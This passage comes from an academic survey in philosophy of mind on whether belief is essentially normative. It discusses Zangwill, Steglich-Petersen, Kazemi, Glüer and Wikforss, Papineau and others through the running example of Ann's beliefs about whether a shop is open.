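3. People who attribute attitudes need not be ready to do this.
4. So norms do not constitute attitudes, at least not in a way that people can know just by understanding what attitudes are.

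The third premise is only that people can competently attribute beliefs without being able to say what makes the attributions true. This may seem false, because if someone challenges my claim that Ann believes the shop is open, I can point out that she is walking toward it with a shopping bag. But Steglich-Petersen distinguishes evidence for a judgment from what makes it true. A footprint on a beach is evidence that somebody walked there, but nobody walked there in virtue of the footprint. Likewise, only a strict behaviorist would say that Ann has her belief in virtue of walking toward the shop with a bag. She may well have it in virtue of something in her brain, but people competently attributed beliefs long before anyone knew what brains do.

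The second argument starts from judgments about rationality:

1. Anyone who makes a normative judgment must be ready to support it with a non-normative one.
2. Judgments about whether people are rational are normative.
3. So anyone who judges that a person is irrational must be ready to support this with a non-normative judgment.
4. Sometimes it is enough to say what attitudes the person has.
5. So judgments about what attitudes people have are not normative.

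The fourth premise is very plausible. If I say that Ann's beliefs about the shop are irrational, I only have to list the three beliefs to explain why. Zangwill cannot consistently reject the other premises, since he applies the Because Constraint to judgments of rationality and thinks that their basis is psychological. In effect, the second argument turns his reason for abandoning the strong form into a proof against it.

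Neither argument directly counts against the weak form. Both conclude that "Ann believes that the shop is open" is not a normative judgment, which is also true on the weak form. Her belief can then be the non-normative fact that places her under rational requirements, which satisfies the Because Constraint.

### Deducing an "ought" from a belief

Steglich-Petersen answers with a dilemma about how we know that beliefs place their owners under requirements. If we had discovered this empirically, as we discovered that water is H2O, someone could fully understand what belief is and still reasonably deny that her beliefs place her under any requirements. He thinks a requirement she could reasonably deny in this way would hardly be a *rational* one.

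Suppose instead that the link is a priori, so that anyone who understands what belief is can know it without investigation. Then we can start from Ann's beliefs, which are non-normative on the weak form, and deduce something about what she ought to believe. This breaks Hume's law, the principle that no normative conclusion follows from non-normative premises alone. Zangwill grants that the link is perhaps a priori, and responds that Hume's law holds for morality but not for rationality. He offers three examples of valid inferences that break it:

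- A person is angry at someone who, as far as she believes, has done her no wrong. So she is irrational.
- A person wills an end and believes that something is a means to it. So, other things being equal, she rationally ought to will the means.
- A person has an experience as of something's being the case. So, other things being equal, it would be rational for her to believe that it is the case.

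Steglich-Petersen suspects that these inferences are not all valid, but he grants them for the sake of argument. He has good reasons for the suspicion. Ann might be angry at a landlord who has cheated her neighbors but not her, without being irrational. She might also want to get to the shop and believe the bus is a means of getting there, but intend to walk. Even when there is only one means, she could avoid irrationality by giving up the end, so it does not obviously follow that she ought to will the means.

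The third example is stronger, but it fits awkwardly with what Zangwill says about dependence in his later paper. He argues there that the facts that make an act wrong do not guarantee that it is wrong, because further facts could defeat them, and he accepts a parallel claim in epistemology. If an experience does not guarantee that a belief is rational, we cannot strictly deduce the belief's rationality from the experience. He could reply that the experience guarantees only a pro tanto requirement, which survives when something outweighs it.

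A better example for his purpose is Ann, who believes that the shop is open, that the lights are on if it is open, and that the lights are off. It seems to follow, without any further assumption, that her beliefs violate a requirement of rationality. If this inference is valid, one could conclude, as Zangwill does, that Hume's law has exceptions. Steglich-Petersen points out that one could instead keep the law and conclude that "Ann is irrational" is not a normative judgment. He gives three reasons for thinking that Zangwill has to argue against this second conclusion rather than assume it is wrong.

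### Whether rationality is normative

One of these reasons is that several philosophers doubt whether anybody ought to be rational. Niko Kolodny argues that we have no reason to be rational as such, and explains why it seems that we do. Suppose Ann believes that the dark window gives her conclusive reason to think that the shop is closed. Rationality then requires her to think that it is closed. It will seem to her that she has a reason to comply, because she already believes that she has one. But she may be wrong, and the requirement adds no reason of its own. John Broome, who takes normativity to be about reasons, reports that he can't find a sense in which rational requirements give us reasons to comply with them. Andrew Reisner has reached a similar conclusion about the rationality of beliefs.

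Steglich-Petersen himself favors a less radical account. He thinks that believing something involves aiming to believe it truly, and that rational requirements specify how to achieve this aim. They would then be no more normative than the advice to boil water if you want tea, and Hume's law does not apply to such advice. This account is clearly partly right, because as long as Ann keeps all three of her beliefs, at least one of them must be false. But she could make her beliefs consistent by giving up a true one and keeping a false one, which would bring her no closer to the truth about the shop. So the account needs more work to explain why she should be consistent whenever she can.

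Zangwill briefly answers Kolodny and Broome in a footnote. He appeals to his definition of "norm", which implies an ought, and avoids talking about reasons because he thinks it causes confusion. But a choice of words can't settle whether Ann ought to be consistent. If nobody ought to be consistent, then by his definition consistency is not a norm.

The second reason is that the usual arguments for Hume's law do not distinguish between kinds of norm. R. M. Hare, for instance, argued that no imperative follows from premises that contain no imperative. If Hare is right, this should hold for "be consistent" as much as for "don't steal". Steglich-Petersen asks what could be normative about a judgment of rationality if it implied nothing about what people should do, what they have reason to do, or what is valuable. If it does imply any of these things, the general arguments apply to it.

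He also argues that if Hume's law has held up everywhere else, an apparent exception gives us some reason to doubt that judgments of rationality are normative. In the same way, someone with good evidence that all ravens are black should doubt that a white bird that looks like a raven is one. This is the weakest of his three reasons, because most of the evidence for Hume's law comes from ethics and so may be a poor guide to rationality. Europeans once had excellent evidence that all swans were white, but it all came from one part of the world, and they were right to give up the generalization when they saw black birds in Australia that were otherwise like swans.

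Steglich-Petersen adds that Zangwill should explain why rationality is an exception. The weak form suggests an explanation. If belief by its nature generates rational requirements, anyone who understands what beliefs are can work out those requirements. Moral duties would be different, because we can understand what it is to kill someone without knowing that killing is wrong. This shows that the weak form is coherent, but it can't persuade anyone who doubts that belief by its nature generates requirements.

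Much of the disagreement is over what "normative" means. Zangwill accepts that most sporting norms may give nobody a reason to do anything, but he still counts them as norms and applies the Because Constraint to them. In that undemanding sense, rationality is normative even if Kolodny is right, because there is a standard of consistency and Ann falls short of it. Unsurprisingly, we can deduce this from her beliefs, just as we can deduce from the players' positions, given the rules of soccer, that somebody is offside. In this sense, however, the weak form amounts only to the claim that there are standards for combining beliefs, not that anyone ought to meet them. In the more demanding sense, in which Ann really ought to be consistent, the inference is controversial and Kolodny's and Broome's doubts apply in full.

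### A normative concept of a non-normative state

Daniel Laurier avoids claims about the nature of belief. In *Intentional Normativism Meets Normative Supervenience and the Because Constraint* (2011), he answers four objections to the claim that people make a normative judgment when they attribute an attitude. He holds only that the concept of belief is normative. The property it picks out need not be, just as the current that melts a fuse need not be normative for an electrician to describe it in normative terms. Schnurr (2017) also treats normativism about the state of belief and normativism about the concept as separate theories.

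This does not protect Laurier from the two arguments. They concern what people must be ready to say when they attribute beliefs, so they apply whether the normativity lies in the state or only in the concept. He therefore disputes their premises. Against the first argument, he points out that one normative judgment can support another, as when I ought to open the window because I ought to let in some fresh air. So when we support "Ann believes that the shop is open" by citing her other attitudes, all of these judgments could still be normative. Steglich-Petersen agrees, but says that the Because Constraint requires the chain to end in something non-normative, such as the fact that I can hardly breathe, whereas attributions of belief need no such ending.

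Laurier objects that the second argument begs the question, because it assumes that attitudes provide *non-normative* support for judgments of rationality. Steglich-Petersen concedes this and replaces the premise with the weaker claim that attitudes are sometimes sufficient support, so that no further support of any kind is necessary. Given the Because Constraint, it follows that attitudes are non-normative. The repair seems to work. A defender of Laurier could say that we stop at Ann's beliefs only because nobody has challenged us to go further. But if somebody did ask what makes it true that she believes the shop is open, most people could only mention more of her attitudes, and we would not conclude that they fail to understand what belief is.

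Elsewhere Laurier observes that philosophers often try to show that attributions of belief are normative by showing that some "ought" follows from them. This test assumes Hume's law, that an "ought" can follow only from something normative. If that assumption is wrong, he says, the whole dispute is pointless. Zangwill has given it up for rationality, so he can say that requirements follow from Ann's beliefs but cannot conclude from this that her beliefs are normative. That suits the weak form, which denies that believing is itself a normative matter. But if Hume's law has no exceptions and requirements do follow from her beliefs, then attributions of belief are normative and the two arguments apply to them again.

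### Beliefs as commitments

Kazemi (2020), in *Propositional Attitudes as Commitments*, accepts nearly everything Steglich-Petersen says about how people attribute beliefs, but still holds that beliefs are normative. He relies on the idea, found in Bilgrami and worked out in most detail by Robert Brandom, that a belief is a commitment. The standard example of a commitment is a promise. A person who believes that something is red takes on a responsibility to accept that it is colored and to defend the belief if someone gives her reason to doubt it. She may have a commitment without being entitled to it, as when she can't defend the belief. She should then give it up, but she still has it until she does.

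Kazemi thinks that commitments explain obligations, and that many philosophers are therefore wrong to treat talk of commitments as just another way of talking about obligations. I ought to meet my friend because I have committed myself to meeting her, not the other way round. The same order of explanation led Zangwill to abandon the strong form. If beliefs are commitments, we can say that Ann's beliefs explain the rational requirements she is under, and that those beliefs are themselves normative.

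This answers Steglich-Petersen's arguments only if commitments are also exempt from the Because Constraint, and Kazemi argues that they are. Someone may have a commitment because he signed a contract. But signing a contract is already a way of undertaking a commitment, so it is not a non-normative fact that explains the commitment. In non-normative terms, some ink ended up on a piece of paper. Kazemi adds that two situations could be alike in every non-normative respect even though a person has a commitment in only one of them.

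This last claim is hard to believe. Signing a contract involves more than putting ink on paper. The signer can read, he means the other party to rely on him, and he lives among people who hold signers to what they have signed. If all of this were the same in two situations, it would be baffling if he had a commitment in only one. John Searle used promising to argue that an "ought" can follow from an "is", starting from the words that the speaker utters. Kazemi could reply that he needs only the weaker claim that people may talk competently about commitments without accepting that commitments depend on such facts. However, someone who said that Tom is committed to paying but that nothing he ever said, did or thought made it so would sound just as confused as the driver who can't say what is good about her car.

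Belief also differs from promising. Kazemi says that undertaking a commitment means binding oneself, and so creating a new norm. But when Ann glances at the window and comes to believe that the lights are off, she doesn't seem to bind herself to anything. Kazemi answers that she is responsible for holding the belief and following up its consequences, not for forming it. This explains how someone can be responsible for a belief she did not choose, but not how she came to undertake the commitment. If having the belief is enough to undertake it, then belief brings responsibilities with it, as the weak form says.

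### Who has to prove what

Steglich-Petersen claims only to have shifted the burden of proof, and he has clearly done so for the strong form. Its defenders have to explain how believing could consist in being under rational requirements, when we constantly use people's beliefs to explain why they are under those requirements. Kazemi's proposal is the best attempt so far, but it works only if commitments are an exception to a principle that seems to apply to them.

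The case against the weak form is less complete. Steglich-Petersen can't use his second argument and also say that judgments of rationality are non-normative, because that argument assumes they are normative. He recognizes this and answers that if rationality is not normative, there was never much reason to accept Normative Essentialism. That is a fair answer, but it makes his case depend on Kolodny and Broome being right, or on his own account of the aim of belief. He acknowledges that he hasn't shown Kolodny and Broome to be right.

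Even so, Zangwill has yet to establish his thesis that the nature of belief generates requirements that people really ought to meet. He says at the start of the 2010 paper that he will not try to motivate it by arguing against non-normative accounts. His examples do not establish it, because someone who thinks that rationality is only a standard of coherence can accept every valid inference among them. He needs an independent reason to think that Ann ought to be consistent. Without one, everything he has shown is compatible with the view that belief is an ordinary psychological state and that "irrational" is just our word for certain combinations of beliefs.

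## Belief as a state that is only open to assessment

If "irrational" is just our word for certain combinations of beliefs, something other than norms has to make Ann's states beliefs in the first place. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss have done the most to defend this evaluative reading, and David Papineau reaches much the same view by a different argument. None of them denies that people often ought to believe what is true. But in *Reasons for Belief and Normativity*, Glüer and Wikforss say normativism requires a genuine "ought" that doesn't depend on the person's goals and doesn't come from another source, such as ethics.

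### What "correct" means

Everyone accepts that Ann's belief that the shop is open is correct if and only if the shop is open. A quick argument from this to normativism is that if her belief is incorrect, she has made a mistake, and surely people ought not to make mistakes. Paul Boghossian argued similarly about words. He thought that since "green" applies correctly only to green things, anyone who means green by it ought to apply it only to green things.

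Glüer and Wikforss reply that "correct" may simply sort beliefs into the true and the false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to sorting objects into chairs and everything else. Someone who needs seats for six guests ought to pick from the chairs, but that is because the guests need seats. Similarly, if there is a rule that people ought to tell the truth, Ann ought to say that the shop is open only if it is open, but that "ought" comes from the rule.

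Some normativists answer that "correct" is always a normative word. Their opponents point out that dictionaries also list non-normative senses. This is weak evidence, because odd uses of a word may show little about its central meaning. People say "I just knew we would lose" after their team wins, and nobody infers that we can know something false. Examples of standards are more persuasive. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The Transparent Failure of Norms to Keep Up Standards of Belief*, mention the rules that used to bar women from driving in Saudi Arabia. A woman who drove there acted incorrectly by that standard, but it doesn't follow that she ought not to have driven. A normativist could reply that this standard was bad and that truth is a good one. But then the "ought" comes from the merits of the standard, not from the mere fact that beliefs can meet it or fail to.

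Normativists can give a more careful answer by using Gideon Rosen's distinction between correctness and the feature that makes something correct. A pianist plays the *Moonlight Sonata* correctly by playing certain notes. When we call her performance correct, we add that it has whatever feature makes performances of that piece correct. Likewise, truth might be the non-normative feature that makes a belief correct, and correctness a further, normative feature.

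The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that this may capture the ordinary notion, but denies that it settles whether the further feature is normative. Both sides also sort beliefs the same way, since a belief is correct in the normativist's sense if and only if it is true. So normativists need to show that the further feature adds something to an account of belief. That seems a fair demand, because if "true" is enough to explain everything the account needs to explain, "correct" can be treated as another word for it.

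### Three versions of the truth norm

Normativists have to say what the truth norm is before they can use it to explain anything about belief, and this has turned out to be surprisingly hard. The table gives three proposals and what each implies for a proposition p.

| Proposed norm | If p is true | If p is false |
|---|---|---|
| You ought to believe p if and only if p is true | You ought to believe p | It is not the case that you ought to believe p |
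| You ought to believe p only if p is true | Nothing follows | It is not the case that you ought to believe p |
| You may believe p if and only if p is true | You may believe p | You may not believe p |

The "ought if and only if" norm would require Ann to believe every truth, including the number of blades of grass on every lawn in London. Nobody could do that, and it is natural to think that people ought to do something only if they can. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi add that Ann can't believe some individual truths without making them false. One such truth might be that the shop is open and Ann doesn't believe that it is.

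The same norm is oddly weak in ruling out false beliefs. If the shop is closed, the "only if" half implies that Ann has no obligation to believe that it is open, but not that she is obliged not to believe it. The norm also obliges her to believe that the shop is closed, but only because it demands that she believe every truth, and that demand has to be dropped.

The "ought only if" norm drops that demand and keeps only the weaker half, so someone could believe nothing but falsehoods without violating it. One might repair it by giving "ought" wide scope, as in Müller's requirement: you ought [to believe p only if p is true]. This rules out believing that the shop is open when it is closed. But Ann could comply by persuading the owner to open it, which is a strange way to correct a false belief.

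Daniel Whiting proposed the version with "may", which avoids these problems. Ann is permitted to leave the grass uncounted, but if the shop is closed, she is not permitted to believe that it is open. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, thinks that this norm makes perfectly good sense but denies that it is built into belief.

The norm that one may believe something if and only if it is true still gives odd results when a belief is true but unsupported by evidence, or supported but false. Suppose that Ann believes on a hunch that the shop is open, and by luck it is. According to the norm, she may believe this. If she instead believes it because she read the hours on the door, but the owner has closed early for a funeral, she may not. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof are inclined to judge such cases the other way round. A normativist can answer that truth is the basic norm and that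 we best satisfy it by following norms of evidence. But Bykvist and Hattiangadi object that a mere permission is too weak to support other norms. If Ann has overwhelming evidence that the shop is open and is wondering whether it is, we want to say that she *ought* to believe it, which doesn't follow from a permission to believe truths.

### Whether a truth norm can guide anyone

Suppose that Ann accepts the "may" norm and tries to apply it. She first has to find out whether the shop is open. Once she has found out, she already has a belief, so the norm can no longer help her form one. Glüer and Wikforss gave this argument in 2009 and restated it in 2010 after Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen criticized it. They added that whatever Ann concludes, the norm will seem to her to favor exactly that belief, so it helps her about as little as advice to work the answer out for herself.

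Steglich-Petersen had first accused them of confusing the condition in the norm, that the shop is open, with Ann's *belief* that it is open. In *The No Guidance Argument*, he accepts that the restated version avoids this mistake, but he thinks it misses the point of a truth norm, which is to settle what kind of consideration matters. He compares the truth norm with a norm on which a belief is correct if and only if it would be pleasant to have. Ann would follow the pleasantness norm by asking herself how it would feel to believe that the shop is open, and the truth norm by looking at the window. She could easily end up with different beliefs, so it matters which norm she follows.

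This answers the claim that a truth norm could never influence anyone, because someone unsure whether truth or pleasantness mattered would learn something by being told which did. But Steglich-Petersen concedes in a footnote that people probably can't form a belief directly because it would be pleasant. If Ann can't do that, she would have looked at the window anyway, and accepting the truth norm changes little about how she thinks. He compares what she believes under one norm with what she would believe under another, whereas Glüer and Wikforss ask what the norm adds to an inquiry she is already making. Both views can be right, since he and they mean different things by guidance.

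Papineau describes an easier way for a truth norm to guide believers. Someone who wants to avoid error can adopt rules for doing so, such as believing p only if she has considered the alternatives, or only if her informants are experts. Ann can check whether the sign on the door is up to date before she makes up her mind about the shop. However, every goal gives rise to rules about how to achieve it, including the goal of not walking to the shop for nothing. This kind of indirect guidance shows only what nobody disputes, that people can pursue the truth.

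The no-guidance argument is also limited in scope. The subjection version only requires a believer to be under the norms, and a law can apply to someone who is in no position to use it. Steglich-Petersen defends the truth norm against the argument, although he denies that belief is essentially normative. The argument most threatens the view that believers must be *guided* by a norm of truth, a view that Glüer and Wikforss also attack on other grounds, including a threatened regress.

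Papineau thinks normativists are more or less forced to make this claim. If they say only that a truth norm applies to every believer, he could agree, because true belief might always turn out to have some moral or personal value. If they add that the norm has no such source, they contradict him without giving a reason. So they need a closer tie between belief and the norm, and guidance is the obvious candidate. This argument is a little quick, since a defender of the subjection version would say that belief consists in being under the norm, which is as close a tie as one could want. But she needs a reason for saying so, and the best-known reasons come from two facts about how people think.

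### Asking whether to believe

When Ann asks herself whether to believe that the shop is open, she considers whether it *is* open, not whether the belief would cheer her up. Philosophers call this the transparency of deliberation. Nishi Shah and David Velleman argue that a truth norm explains it better than any account of belief in terms of dispositions alone.

Cowie and Greenberg (2018), in *Constitutivism about Epistemic Normativity*, set out the argument before attacking it. Suppose that a belief is a state that responds to evidence. If beliefs respond *only* to evidence, wishful thinking can't produce them. Yet if Ann's longing for milk has convinced her, without her noticing, that the shop is open, she surely believes it. If beliefs respond to evidence among other things, Ann should be able to let her longing count openly while she deliberates, and it seems that she can't. Shah and Velleman's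 account allows for both the wishful belief and this limit on deliberation. Wishful thinking is possible because people can violate norms. But someone who asks what to *believe* is using the concept of belief, which includes the truth norm, so she applies that norm to herself.

Cowie and Greenberg object that people often apply a norm to themselves and then don't follow it. To explain why deliberation is always transparent, Shah and Velleman need the principle that anyone who takes a response to be correct will be moved to respond that way. This principle is false of action, as weakness of will and depression show. Perhaps belief is different. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith have argued that nobody can knowingly believe against the evidence, because a person's beliefs shape what the evidence seems to her to be. Cowie and Greenberg answer that this is possible, though perhaps irrational, and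 cite David Hume, who judged that he had no good reason to believe in the external world but couldn't help believing in it.

A normativist could claim only that *rational* people's deliberation is transparent. But a defender of the rival account could similarly claim that rational belief responds only to evidence, and that wishful belief is not rational. Using the word "rational" here is compatible with the evaluative reading, which has always allowed that some ways of believing are rational, so it would not help to object that the rival account now relies on a norm too.

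Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof grant that if the truth norm were the only norm on belief that Ann accepted, it would be natural for only considerations of truth to move her in deliberation. They object that the norm, in its only plausible form, is a permission. When Ann concludes that the shop is open, it follows that she *may* believe this. The norm would still let her wonder whether the belief would be painful or disloyal and decide against it. In real deliberation, once she has concluded that the shop is open, she has nothing left to decide. An "ought" would explain this, but it would also bring back the duty to count the grass.

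Perhaps anyone who deliberates is trying to reach a belief one way or the other. Then, if Ann may not believe that the shop is closed, her only option is to believe that it is open. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof reply that this explanation depends on what the deliberator is trying to do, so the norm no longer explains transparency by itself. People also sometimes withhold belief for reasons unrelated to evidence. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof take an example from Jane Friedman, in which someone feels that it would be morally corrupt to have any opinions about Middle East politics.

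They also consider Conor McHugh's idea that a true belief is good as a belief, a false one is bad, and withholding falls in between. On this view, Ann would do best to believe the truth. But something can be good of its kind without giving anyone a reason to get it. For example, excellent safe-cracking skills are good in a safe-cracker, but this gives the rest of us no reason to learn them.

A more basic worry about their objection is that Ann can't conclude that the shop is open without already believing it, so no question remains. This seems right, but it supports the evaluative reading more than normativism, because no norm is needed to close the question. It may also explain why pleasantness has no influence. If Ann concludes that believing the shop is open would be pleasant, she has formed a belief about pleasure but still has no view about the shop.

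The remaining question is why people treat truth as what matters when they ask what to believe. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof suggest that people simply endorse the standard that correct beliefs are true ones. This would be a fact about human psychology, and Sullivan-Bissett traces the standard itself to belief's biological function. But people endorse plenty of standards that they don't always apply, so it is not obvious why endorsing this one should shut out other considerations so completely. Their suggestion therefore faces a problem similar to the one Cowie and Greenberg raised for Shah and Velleman. McHugh denies that deliberation is strictly transparent. If he is right, there is less to explain, and an account on which beliefs mostly respond to evidence may be enough.

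### "It's open, but I don't believe it"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed something absurd about sentences such as "The shop is open, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could easily be true, since a shop can be open without the speaker believing it. Thinking it would be just as absurd as saying it aloud, so the explanation probably has to do with belief and not only with conversation. Thomas Baldwin has proposed that believing something involves a normative commitment to its truth.

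Cowie and Greenberg examine a version of this idea that uses the truth norm. If the norm holds, anyone who accepts that the shop is open is committed to accepting that it is correct to believe that it is. Ann's thought therefore commits her to thinking, "It is correct to believe that the shop is open, but I don't believe it." But thoughts of that form are not absurd. Many people think, often rightly, "I ought to give money to charity, but I don't."

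If it is irrational not to do what one judges one ought to do, as a normativist might say, then Ann is irrational to keep the money, but not to notice that she has kept it. To show that her thought is irrational, the normativist would need the principle that no rational person ever judges "it would be correct to do this, and I'm not doing it". That principle is false, because anyone capable of honest self-criticism can rationally make that judgment.

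A simpler explanation requires no norm. If Ann believed the whole sentence, she would believe its first half, that the shop is open. That would make the second half false, so her belief in the whole sentence could never be true. She can work this out without checking whether the shop is open. The explanation assumes that people who believe "p and q" also believe p. Wedgwood would call this a rational disposition, and it is one, but the explanation only requires that people have it, not that it be rational.

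Cowie and Greenberg expect their strategy to work against other arguments of this type, and there is a good general reason to agree. Normativists want to use norms to explain why people *can't* think in certain ways, but people can usually break norms, so a norm is an unpromising explanation of why something is impossible.

### Where the norms come from

Papineau thinks that ordinary values, rather than belief itself, explain why people so often ought to get things right. Doctors have a moral duty to find out which treatments work, just as drivers have a moral duty to drive carefully, and nobody concludes that driving has its own special kind of normativity. Knowing when Tottenham Hotspur are playing has personal value for Papineau. Some historians value the truth about the past for its own sake, and he allows that truth may occasionally have aesthetic value.

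On a purely instrumental account, people ought to seek the truth only so far as it serves goals they have. Papineau's norms depend instead on what is valuable, whether or not anyone has adopted it as a goal. His account therefore better explains why a doctor who doesn't care about her patients still ought to know which drugs work.

Both accounts face the objection that a false belief is always a mistake, even when nothing of value depends on it. Papineau accepts that believing falsely is sometimes not wrong. In his view, if you have the kings of ancient Assyria in the wrong order but will never act on it or tell anyone, you have done nothing you ought not to do. His most striking case is John, who has an untreatable cancer that runs in his family. John feels great, is confident that he is healthy, and never bothers to take the simple test that would show otherwise. His mistake spares him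 a lot of misery, and Papineau sees nothing wrong with it as long as it makes no practical difference to anybody.

Most of us would still call John's belief unjustified. Papineau replies that such verdicts are like verdicts about chess moves. If you don't care about winning and your opponent would be badly upset to lose, moving your queen may be your best move, but it doesn't follow that you ought to make it. When we call the move "best", we assume that winning is worthwhile. Similarly, when we call a belief "unjustified", we assume that avoiding error is worthwhile, which it usually is.

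Papineau discusses only norms of truth, but one can extend his view to coherence. On this view, Ann ought to resolve the inconsistency among her three beliefs because she needs milk, or because a neighbor is about to ask her whether the shop is open. If nothing depended on the beliefs, they would still be inconsistent, but there would be nothing she ought to do about it. Anyone who thinks that people ought to be rational as such will reject this, so the dispute that divides Zangwill from Kolodny and Broome arises here too.

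In Papineau's favor, it is very hard to see how a special norm of belief would be weighed against other norms. If John's carelessness is a wrong of its own kind, we need some way to compare it with the distress he avoids. But once we set aside the moral and personal harms of error, nothing seems left to make one such wrong worse than another. And if we can't weigh the wrong at all, it is unclear how it bears on what John ought to do.

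A normativist could reply that these norms govern how people respond to the evidence they have, while taking a medical test is an action, so the two never compete. Papineau anticipates something like this. He admits that his examples are all about gathering evidence, and he is willing to grant that people can't help matching their beliefs to the evidence in front of them, but he denies that they always ought to. Suppose you have bet a large sum that you won't blink when something flies toward your eye, and you know it won't hit you. You will blink anyway, because evolution has made you that way, but nobody would say that you ought to.

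He also imagines a community of "schmelievers", whose states come from perception and guide their actions just as ours do, but who have no general commitment to truth. Suppose we decide that they don't count as believers, because our concept of belief requires some sensitivity to a truth norm. That would be a fact about how we classify people, and nothing would follow about what anyone ought to do. I think it more natural to say that schmelievers do have beliefs and are sometimes careless about them. But the example doesn't count against the subjection version, whose defenders can say that schmelievers are subject to the truth norm and ignore it.

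Some philosophers look for a source of norms that is closer to belief than ordinary values are. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, belief's aim at truth can be understood as an intention of the believer, a function that regulates our cognitive processes, or a norm. An intention or a function might explain norms without presupposing them. In *Transparency, Doxastic Norms, and the Aim of Belief*, Steglich-Petersen (2013) identifies the main challenge, which is that the aim must be weak enough to allow for the many influences on belief that are unrelated to truth, but strong enough to explain the norms. If only Ann's longing for milk produced her belief about the shop, and that belief still counts as aiming at truth, the aim seems too weak to give her much reason to reconsider.

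We also need some value to get from a state's biological function to an "ought". Papineau himself thinks that beliefs have the function of carrying information that helps desires to select successful actions. But some human hormones have the function of making us aggressive in competition, and it doesn't follow that we ought to be aggressive.

### Clocks, hearts and beliefs

If people assess beliefs by standards that come from elsewhere, beliefs are in this respect like many other things. Yoo raises this point in *The Normativity of Intentionality* while trying to work out what Davidson meant by the "normative element" in the mental, which Davidson held was essential to thought and found nowhere else. This element might be that we can assess thoughts as justified, valid, appropriate and so on. But we can also assess table settings, clocks, hearts and livers, and being open to assessment is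 arguably essential to them too. Perhaps nothing would be a clock if it couldn't keep time well or badly. So being open to assessment doesn't show that a state belongs to a mind.

A defender of the evaluative reading can agree, because she doesn't claim that being open to assessment makes a state a belief. On Glüer and Wikforss's view, a state is a belief because of its functional role. A heart has no such role, because it neither responds to evidence nor takes part in reasoning. A clock comes closer, since it shows a time and can be wrong about it. But it doesn't use the time and a shop's opening hours to conclude that it is too late to buy milk. This also explains why we assess clocks differently from beliefs. We call a clock slow but never irrational, because standards of rationality don't apply to it.

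This answer depends on describing the role accurately, and some beliefs hardly respond to evidence at all. Velleman accounts for them by saying that a belief is a state regulated by mechanisms *designed* to track the truth, even when something stops them from doing so. Glüer and Wikforss object, as they do to normativism, that this would let a state stray much too far from the evidence and still count as a belief. They suggest looking at the whole role, including the part belief plays in reasoning. Suppose Ann is so loyal to the shop that no evidence could convince her it had run out of milk. She will still infer that she can buy some there and set off, whereas someone who merely daydreams about a well-stocked shop usually won't. Glüer and Wikforss call this the most promising way forward but don't claim to have worked it out in full.

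The defender must also describe the role without using "ought". In *The Revisability View of Belief*, Helton separates the claim that beliefs do respond to evidence from the claim that they ought to, and the defender can include only the first in the description. Yoo would say this leaves out something essential. She thinks being open to assessment is only one part of the normative element, and that norms of rationality also help determine which belief someone has. Davidson's example is a person who believes that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If she says something that seems to show that she also believes Tahiti is west of Honolulu, we have probably misunderstood her, because a belief's identity depends largely on its logical relations to other beliefs. But Rey's answer about "if" applies here too, because a logical connection is not by itself a norm.

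The word "reason" raises the difficulty again. Glüer and Wikforss insist that a reason can explain a belief only if it supports the belief to some extent. A knock on the head might cause someone to believe that there is beer in the fridge, but it would not be her reason for believing it. So the role that makes Ann's state a belief includes a relation of support between what she believes and her grounds for believing it. If support only means making something more likely to be true, it is no more normative than truth, and the evaluative reading can distinguish Ann from a clock. Glüer and Wikforss examine the main arguments that reasons for belief are normative in a stronger sense and find none of them convincing. But anyone who thinks that having a reason already puts a person under some pressure to believe will say that their functional role includes norms after all.

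## Whether a norm that defines belief can be broken

People can reason badly and still have beliefs, but there seem to be limits. If nothing Ann saw or heard ever affected her supposed belief that the shop was open, and she never used it in deciding what to do, we would hardly call it a belief. Normativists often describe such limits as norms that believers must meet. But "must" is ambiguous. Drivers must stop at red lights, though they often don't. Bachelors must be unmarried in a different sense, and no bachelor ever breaks that rule, because a man who marries stops being a bachelor. If "believers must respond to evidence" is like the statement about bachelors, it describes what a believer is rather than what a believer should do.

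### The argument from constitution

In 2009 Glüer and Wikforss turned this contrast into an argument against normativism. Applied to belief, it runs as follows:

1. A requirement prescribes something only if the people it applies to could violate it.
2. If meeting a requirement is part of having a belief, anyone who fails to meet it lacks the belief.
3. So nobody who has the belief could violate the requirement.
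4. So the requirement prescribes nothing to believers.

García-Carpintero notes in *Constitutive vs. Normative Accounts of Speech and Mental Acts* that Kevin Mulligan had already suggested something similar. He proposed that the relations that give thoughts and words their meanings are "internal", meaning that they hold because of what the related things are. An intention to buy milk is internally related to buying milk, since nothing else would fulfill it.

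Words provide an illustration. Suppose Ann calls every old building "arcane". Most of us would say she is misusing the word. But if a word has a certain meaning for her only as long as she uses it in accordance with that meaning, then she means "ancient" by "arcane" and is applying it correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this verdict on such cases to Davidson. On this view, such cases involve no mistake for a rule of meaning to forbid.

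The first premise, that a norm must be possible to violate, is the most open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it somewhat controversial, but plausible, because there seems to be little point in forbidding the impossible. The norm against lying may apply even to a saint who is incapable of lying, but other people can violate it. No believer could violate a requirement that was built into belief. Like a bylaw against being in two places at once, it would add nothing to anyone's duties.

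The argument applies only to the conformity version, the only one of the four theses that makes meeting a norm a condition of believing. Even against that version, it shows only that if people must be rational to some degree to have beliefs, this minimal rationality is a fact about what believers are and not something anyone ought to achieve. It doesn't show that people could have beliefs without being at all rational.

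Timothy Schroeder (not the Schroeder who reviewed Wedgwood's book) reaches a similar verdict on Davidson in *Donald Davidson's Theory of Mind is Non-Normative* (2003). He distinguishes a norm's categorization scheme, which sorts things into those that comply and those that don't, from its force-maker, which gives the norm its authority. A speed limit, for example, sorts drivers by whether they exceed a certain speed, and the law gives it force. An engineer studying road wear might sort drivers the same way without requiring any of them to slow down.

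Schroeder thinks that philosophers who call Davidson's theory normative have overlooked this difference. The principle of charity sorts patterns of thought into more and less rational ones, and Davidson uses it to say what people think, much as the engineer uses her measurements. Using it this way gives no one a reason to be more rational. Schroeder's point doesn't depend on whether people could break the norm, which is an advantage because most defenders of the conformity version allow people to be irrational quite often.

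### Requirements that a believer can partly break

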